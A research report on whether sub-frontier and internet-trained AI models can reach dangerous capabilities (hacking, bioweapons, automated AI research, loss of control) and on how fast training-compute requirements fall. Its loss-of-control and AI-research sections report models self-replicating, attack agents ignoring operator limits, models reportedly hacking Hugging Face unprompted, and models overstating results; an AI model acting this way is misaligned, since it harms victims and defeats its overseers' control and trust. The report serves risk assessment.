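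The weakness did not last long among open models. Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai was concerned enough to delay publishing the parameters for two weeks while it worked on safety controls. GLM-5.3 was not at the frontier overall, and it still failed most of the time on harder tests. It solved 105 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym with two hours allowed, according to Z.ai's figure cited in noze's company blog post *GLM-5.3*. But a developer that trains for one dangerous skill can get much closer to the leaders in that skill than in overall ability.

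Tests on real software support the same conclusion. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Mozilla's published fixes into attacks on Firefox. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours for each version and needed 12 in its fastest attempt. Loading a web page was enough for the attack to read a file on the victim's computer. None of the companies that hosted the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

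The price of about $1,000 per version is a little misleading, because the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for them. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla did not yet know about and later repaired in late October. A similar effort against Chrome, costing about $100,000, produced no working attack, though Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would fail.

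Earlier in the year, this kind of work had demonstrated frontier ability. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The experiments differ too much to compare the two models directly, but an open-weight model has now succeeded at a task that once required scarce human experts or restricted access to a frontier model.

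Criminals are already using models below the frontier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon), that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets AI agents run a hacking campaign, with either "cheap, capable open models" or access to closed models from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

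The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, however. The findings are reassuring about ordinary defences but much less so about models below the frontier, because attacks on old weaknesses do not need a frontier model.

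An attack in late August shows how much damage models below the frontier can do. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe the security firm GreyNoise's investigation of one person who used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and exploited two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang write for a venture capital firm, which may gain from interest in security products, but the count comes from GreyNoise.

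These events fit the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Nobody has publicly shown a sub-frontier model getting through a large, actively defended network on its own, or causing lasting damage to a power grid. The evidence is much stronger for large numbers of ordinary break-ins than for a single catastrophic one.

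### Biological weapons

AI could help someone make a biological weapon in two ways. A general language model can explain techniques, plan experiments and suggest why they failed. A specialised biological model is trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and can predict what a molecule does or design a new one. This kind of model is mainly useful to people who already know what to ask and how to test the answer.

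General models acquired much of the relevant knowledge some time ago. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%. By late 2026 o3 was well below the frontier, so a sub-frontier model can outscore experts, at least on this test.

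*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best overall estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a much larger one.

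The trial used the frontier models of mid-2025, so it is fairly direct evidence about models that were below the frontier a year later. It suggests that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It can't rule out a larger effect for people with some training, who may be the more worrying group, and newer models may be better at teaching.

Danger is harder to judge by distance from the frontier for specialised models, because the best ones are small by the standards of language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute by the usual formula. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, used about 1.1 × 10^24. An earlier Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM, has 100 billion parameters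 and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23.

| Model or legal threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, for protein shapes | about 3 × 10^21 |
| INTELLECT-1, a general model from an internet run | 6 × 10^22 |
| **2023 US threshold for biological sequence models** | **10^23** |
| xTrimoPGLM, for proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3, for proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2, for DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |
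| Llama 3.1 405B, a general model | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| **2023 US threshold for all other models** | **10^26** |

The two thresholds in the table come from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

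The order did not explain its numbers, but there are good reasons for a thousandfold difference. A general model is trained on everything from French grammar to tax law, and only a small part of its compute goes to biology. A sequence model is trained only on DNA or proteins, so the same number of operations produces far more biological skill. A single threshold of 10^26 operations would also have covered no biological model in late 2023, when the largest, xTrimoPGLM, had used less than a hundredth of that amount.

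Even the lower threshold is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, whose developers later shared a Nobel Prize, used roughly a thirtieth of that much compute. A biological model's abilities depend heavily on which sequences are in its training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing them, but someone with the missing data could try to add it through further training.

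In the most striking result so far, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design complete genomes for harmless viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). These viruses are among the smallest and best understood, and the expert team could build and test hundreds of candidates. No one has shown that a model can design a virus that spreads between people, and a malicious group without such a laboratory would struggle to tell whether a design worked.

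Design tools could also weaken one of the main defences, the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used freely available models to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

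The largest distributed training runs over the internet had used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025, a sixth of the compute used to train Evo 2. A biological model trained with that much compute would have exceeded the order's threshold for such models. Groups training over the internet are therefore already close to the largest biological models in compute. To train a similar model, they would still need the right data and expertise, and no group is known to have tried.

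### Automated AI research

An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers might greatly speed up the development of more capable systems, including dangerous ones. It would have to come up with ideas that improve on existing methods, test them and judge honestly whether they worked, which even frontier models have trouble doing.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, without having seen it. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

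This was a single problem, and plenty of useful research is less original. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found much faster progress on tasks with clear answers. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks in late 2026. METR estimates that the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

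At that pace, being slightly behind makes a big difference on long tasks. Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. A model with a time horizon of h hours then completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/h). On a 27-hour task:

| Model | Time horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 27 hours | 50% |
| Six months behind | about 8.5 hours | about 11% |
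| A year behind | about 2.7 hours | about 0.1% |

Real mistakes are less evenly spread, and a user can retry or split up the task, so these numbers are only an illustration. They help explain why long research projects seem to need the strongest models. Research also requires compute for experiments, which groups with small budgets lack. A sub-frontier model may still usefully assist a skilled researcher, but it is far from able to replace one.

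The doubling time also limits how long this reassurance can last. A model a year behind the frontier has a tenth of the leader's time horizon, but if the trend continues, models that far behind will match today's leader in a year.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. In the most serious version, the system would have to deceive the people watching it, obtain money and computers, and keep running while companies and governments tried to shut it down. Alexander's argument about the advantage of frontier models seems most persuasive for this harm, because defenders could use stronger models against a sub-frontier system.

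Some of the component skills have appeared in much weaker models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues gave software tools to two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters each and asked them to make working copies of themselves. One succeeded in half of its trials and the other in 90%. But they copied themselves on a computer they already had access to, and nobody tried to stop them. Surviving on other people's machines would require hacking, which sub-frontier models still do unreliably against good defences.

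Disobedience doesn't require a strong model either. According to Ezra and Zhang, the agents in the attack that GreyNoise investigated ignored a list of 28 countries that their operator had told them to avoid. The operator had lost control in a narrow sense, and the attack had victims in those countries. The harm came from a careless criminal giving an unreliable system a lot of freedom, and nothing suggests that the agents had hidden aims or would have resisted being switched off.

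In a more alarming incident, models from OpenAI, a frontier developer, tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. This single incident is limited evidence that defenders do not always need the strongest model. It is also a reminder that control may fail first at the frontier.

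### How much capability does each harm need?

The levels below are estimates for late 2026. Each is a fixed level of ability, so as the frontier advances, a harm that now requires a frontier model may later require only a sub-frontier one.

| Harm | Level it appears to need | What sub-frontier models have done | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Low: small models on consumer hardware | Produced faces and voices that people can barely tell from real ones | How much fraud small models cause, since the model is usually unknown |
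| Disinformation | Low | Written messages as persuasive as those of larger models | That cheap mass campaigns change political outcomes |
| Attacks on poorly protected systems | Moderate: open-weight models some months behind the frontier | Helped one person break into 395 organisations | A catastrophe from many such attacks |
| Attacks on well-protected systems | High: close to the frontier, at least in hacking | Compromised six versions of Firefox but failed on Chrome | Getting through a large, actively defended network unaided |
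| Biological weapons, with a general model | Uncertain: the knowledge is available below the frontier, but practical skill is a barrier | Outscored virologists on written questions | A clear benefit to novices in the laboratory |
| Biological weapons, with a specialised model | Unrelated to the general frontier: the largest models use about 10^24 FLOP | Designed working viruses that infect bacteria | Designing a virus that spreads between people |
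| Automated AI research | At or beyond the current frontier | Completed shorter technical tasks | Inventing methods as good as those of leading researchers |
| Lasting loss of control | Probably beyond the current frontier | Copied themselves in undefended tests and ignored instructions | Surviving a determined effort to shut them down |

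## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A small developer's lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the speed of software progress. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute is more than six years behind. If it falls tenfold, the lag is three years, and if it falls sixtyfold, about 20 months. Researchers have published estimates close to each of these rates.

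### A shift to the left

On a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, the line for any one set of methods slopes upwards, because more compute gives a more capable model. A better method moves the line to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute.

Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50 on some test, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. New methods then cut the compute needed for every score by a factor of ten:

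| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with the old methods | Score with the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 40 | 50 |
| 10^24 | 50 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 60 | 70 |

A small developer can now reach a score of 50 with a tenth of the compute it used to need. A larger one can keep using 10^24 FLOP and reach 60, which used to take 10^25 FLOP. Researchers would say that the larger developer has ten times as much "effective compute" as before, meaning its real compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

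If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. The compute halves every 12 × log 2 / log g months, a formula that makes it easier to compare studies that report an annual factor with studies that report a halving time.

### The main estimates

The most widely cited estimate comes from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well each one predicts text to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study for its figure of 2 to 6 times a year. But the data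 end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so the estimate is better read as a past rate than a current one.

Aaron Scher, who works at the same institute as Barnett, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025):

1. Choose a level of capability on an index that averages the results of about ten common tests.
2. Go through the models that reached this level in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than any before it.
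3. Fit a line through these record-holders. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level.
4. Repeat this for other levels and combine the slopes.

A weighted average of the slopes showed the compute needed for a given capability falling about 60-fold a year, while the median showed a 16-fold fall. Taking other studies into account, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

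Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and was more capable, but was trained with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 40-fold in a year.

In 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the published estimates. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho does not hold this guess very firmly.

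| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3 times | 8 months |
| Scher (2025), measured | Models from 2023–2025, including gains from post-training | Lines through record-holders | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |
| Scher (2025), forecast | The following year | Judgement | 20 times (2 to 200) | about 3 months |
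| Ho (2026) | All training | Judgement | 10 times (2 to 50) | between 3 and 4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

There are few models to compare, and a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. This is not credible, but Scher's weighted average includes one capability level with a slope of 30,000 times a year. The median is therefore safer to use than the average. When Scher left out two models that a critic considered unusually wasteful, the median stayed at 16 while the average fell from 60 to 44.

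Results also depend on which models researchers compare. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and their data support three very different figures:

- Improvements shared by all developers cut the compute for a given score by 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year.
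- The least compute with which any major developer reached a fairly low score fell 50-fold over the whole period.
- With small developers included, that minimum fell almost 8,000-fold.

The first figure describes the typical developer, and the other two describe the most efficient one. The most efficient developer matters more for safety, since it takes only one group to build a dangerous model. But picking the model that used the least compute out of hundreds also makes it more likely that its developers trained it for the test, or that its recorded compute is too low.

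The same data undermine the assumption in Ho's 2024 estimate that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times more efficiently. Even within a single company, some models were over 40 times more efficient than others. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, had already argued that this assumption could make estimates much too high or too low, a criticism that Ho accepts may be "devastating".

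Test scores can exaggerate progress too. Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models and can train for them, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Ho makes only a small allowance for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Post-training accounts for some of the difference between the older and newer figures. Ho's 2024 study left it out. Scher's index scores finished models, so it includes the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher thinks this omission makes little difference, since post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in the data. But the benefits were large. Ho and another researcher, Arden Berg, estimated that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics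 tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. Part of that gain comes from using more compute each time someone uses the model, because it thinks for longer.

The falling price of using AI models is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to train them is falling. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of using a model with a given capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of capability. For open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of hard science questions, the factor is only 3.22 a year after adjusting for better chips. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because the result is cheap to run. Using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the cost of use by about a factor of ten, so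 a capability can become cheaper to use while its training compute rises. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against being reassured by the similarity of several estimates of around 3 or 4 times a year, since some measure training and others measure use.

One large study suggests much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from older models still described newer models well. If better software had been cutting the compute needed for these scores tenfold each year, newer models should have exceeded the limits, but they did so steadily only in mathematical reasoning.

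Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress on a mathematics test, where shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 11 over the same period, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. Programs can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to produce good training data and to use RL. Programs can also check whether a hacking attack worked, so the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill may fall faster than the compute needed for good advice on laboratory work.

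### Catching up and breaking new ground

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often conflate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better software, for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how capable a very large model would have been with older methods, and developers rarely train one that way to find out.

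Catch-up progress matters more for distributed training below the frontier, because the leaders will almost certainly have had any dangerous capability first.

Mertens and colleagues found that better software contributed much more to progress among smaller models than at the frontier, where differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data, enough by itself to account for the whole improvement. A developer with modest compute can therefore benefit a great deal from software progress and still have little chance of overtaking the leaders.

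Catching up is likely to be quicker, because followers already know the capability is possible and can copy the leaders' methods or train on their outputs.

### Better data and stronger teachers

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could have produced a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should have been about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has several improvements, but its design is not different enough to make that plausible. Ho thinks most of the gain came from data.

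Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public training dataset and a published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 dataset was text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. At the largest scale, the better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and the better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

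Using the 2025 data and recipe together instead of those from 2019 gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, much less than the usual estimates. Patel and Han suggest several reasons. Their models may have been too small to benefit from some improvements, their tests were easy, and they did not study synthetic data (training text written by other models). They also left out post-training, which they think produced many of the gains of the last two years. Their result is therefore better evidence about the relative importance of data and recipes in small models than about the overall speed of progress.

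Better data can make a model look more generally capable than it is. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would easily win a quiz about obscure forum posts from 2008. The comparison illustrates that much of the progress is in skills that developers deliberately train for. Someone who wanted to train a model in a dangerous skill with little compute would need data or practice tasks for that skill, as Z.ai had when it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking.

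The cheapest source of such data is often a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. By the usual accounting, this is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. However, that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT.

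Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller developer uses that model's answers to train a nearly equal one with 10^24 FLOP. On Scher's graph, the compute needed for that capability has fallen 100-fold. That is what the second developer needed, but it does not show that anyone could have reached the capability with 10^24 FLOP before the larger model existed. Ho adds that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not extend the frontier. If no one had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation would not give a developer with 10^25 FLOP a better model than the best one available.

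Followers' fast progress may therefore depend on leading companies continuing to train stronger models for them to learn from. Followers would learn less if those companies stopped improving their models, or if they hid or blocked the useful outputs, as Anthropic does with advanced hacking requests. No one has measured how much either would slow followers down. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. However, it is difficult to tell which models developers trained by distillation.

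Distillation's need for a stronger teacher offers limited reassurance about dangers that have already appeared at the frontier, because such a teacher exists and may even be an open-weight model. Scher's figures, which include distilled models, are appropriate as long as followers have access to suitable teachers. They would be a poor guide to a world in which governments had stopped frontier training, or to any capability that no model yet has.

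### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The main objection to these estimates is that many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger training runs. On the graph, such an improvement makes the line steeper as well as moving it to the left. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. It makes little difference to small models but has become very important for large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a sensible range, helps models of all sizes.

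If most improvements resemble multi-query attention, a small developer gains much less from software progress than the historical averages suggest. The averages themselves are also flawed, because leading developers increased their compute every year while adopting better methods. A study that does not account for scale will attribute the growing benefit of old methods to new ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual improvements save by removing them from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The improvements included better optimisers and ways of encoding word order, and most of them individually saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes tested, including the switch to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM,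 an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, which overstates the total because the improvements overlap.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute that developers were using in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gave a gain of about 77 times. The gains from the smaller improvements made since 2017 did not grow in this way.

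The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making the model larger. Later researchers found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. The difference between the two policies grows with model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they can explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

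The first version of their work projected a total gain of about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, relative to an LSTM, for a developer whose compute grew with the trend for notable AI models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares this with a gain of only 155-fold for a developer who used 10^18 FLOP throughout.

| Developer's compute | Gain, 2017–2025 | Halving time | Yearly gain |
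|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the trend | 21,400 times | about 7 months | 3.5 times |
| Stays at 10^18 FLOP | 155 times | about 13 months | 1.9 times |

Even the lower figure comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer. Anyone who trains a language model today already has that gain and cannot get it again. Gundlach and colleagues stress that measured progress depends heavily on the point of comparison. In their projections, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as developers use more compute, but its advantage over a plain Transformer stays at a factor of two. Comparisons with the LSTM could therefore keep showing rapid progress even if nobody improved on current models.

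### How far to trust the extrapolation

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while INTELLECT-1 has over 300 times as many. The Transformer runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, but the projections go up to about 10^23. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a very large error in the projection, and the slope may also change at larger scales.

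Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain up to 2023 has already changed a good deal between versions. It is 6,930 times in the version listed by the ICML conference and 3,360 times in their revised paper. One of their sensitivity checks gives a range of 485 to 35,860, and another gives 17 to over 2 million. The figure for small runs is also unsettled, because an early version of the paper puts the gain at 10^18 FLOP at only 20 times. They acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

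Some evidence suggests that the team understates the effect of scale. The team treats mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold saving in compute, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the saving grew with compute. A commenter on the team's own summary, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, argues for a three- to sixfold saving.

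But scale-dependence can't explain everything. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely reason. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and their study does not cover RL.

The objection is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a developer with constant compute would have received the full threefold yearly gain from 2012 to 2023. It affects Scher's method less, because that method compares the compute developers actually used to reach the same capability. If the smaller run lost some of the benefit of a new technique, the result already includes that loss. Scale-dependence could still make future catch-up slower than it was in 2023–2025, and Scher's lines are weak evidence about runs much smaller than those in the data.

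### What this means at the scale of distributed runs

The largest internet runs used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 350,000 times as much compute as the small developer in Forethought's comparison. The figure of 155 therefore applies much better to someone experimenting on a few chips than to an organised distributed project.

The "compute frontier" in the projections by Gundlach and colleagues is also well below the largest training runs. It follows the trend for notable models, which Ho puts at close to 10^23 FLOP in 2024–2025, when the largest companies were already using over 10^25. The 21,400-fold gain therefore applies at roughly the scale that training runs over the internet have reached.

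Between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, the projected gain rises from 155 to 21,400, or about 2.7 times for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would get about a seventh of the gain available at 10^26, while a run of 10^18 would get less than a two-thousandth. This rough calculation stretches an already long extrapolation, so only the contrast between the two runs is useful. It suggests that distributed projects at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lose some of the benefit of scale-dependent methods, but much less than small experimenters do.

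Some improvements may even favour smaller training runs. Patel and Han argue that selecting data carefully matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. Large models can learn from almost any useful text, and may do worse if filtering leaves them with too little data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering similarly helped at low compute but became counterproductive once compute was high enough. If data has been the main source of progress, a run well below the frontier could still get much of the benefit.

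*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on automated AI research, considers the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, progress would stall if compute stopped growing. The paper also allows that developers short of compute might look for algorithms suited to small runs. Distributed groups have a much stronger reason to search for these than leading companies, which have had little need for them because they could always build a larger cluster.

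Small models may be at the greatest disadvantage in RL, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn this way. A model that makes 64 attempts at a problem, with a 1% chance of success on each, will solve it at least once 47% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, this falls to 0.6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Forethought reports that in several studies, RL stopped improving small models at a much lower level of performance than larger, longer-trained ones. Ho similarly thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the same idea became very valuable for models on the scale of GPT-4.

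Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. No one has measured how the benefit of RL changes with training compute in the way that Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. This would be hard to measure because the result also depends on the model's earlier data and training. It is also unclear how small a model is too small for RL. Better pre-training data can raise a small model's initial success rate, and a developer can start with easier problems or with worked solutions from a stronger model. A distributed group could also avoid the problem by applying RL to a large open-weight model.

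## How soon could a distributed run match what today's frontier models can do?

Software progress reduces the compute needed to match today's frontier models, but a distributed group still has to obtain that smaller amount. By late 2026, the best-documented model trained from scratch over the internet was about as good as a strong open model from 2023. How soon a distributed run could match today's frontier models depends on the current gap in compute, how fast distributed runs grow, and how fast the compute requirement falls.

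### The record so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented training run completed over the internet. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without permission and earn cryptocurrency for contributing. At least 70 participants joined, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round.

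The run used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that sends much less data. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared its changes to the model. At full precision, these changes would have taken up 288 gigabytes. SparseLoCo splits them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, so each participant sends about 2 gigabytes. SparseLoCo also keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of this to the next round, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. Sharing took about 70 seconds per round, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time training.

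Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is the closest older match to Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but was up to five points worse on some tests of common sense. Training Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B, though Covenant-72B benefited from newer and better-filtered data. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B beat Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B on a mathematics test by 26.3% to 10.7%, but lost on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 55.0% to 63.2%. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

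| Internet run | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Closest older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | Slightly below Llama 2 7B (2023) |
| Consilience (2025), 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% | Below Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B (2026), 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | Llama 2 70B (2023) |
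| Orion-100B (2026), 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Not reported | None: an early test |
| Teutonic-I (2026), 8.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 75.3% | Above Llama 2 70B |

Consilience, a training run by the company Nous Research, used about five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. Data and training methods matter a great deal at this scale.

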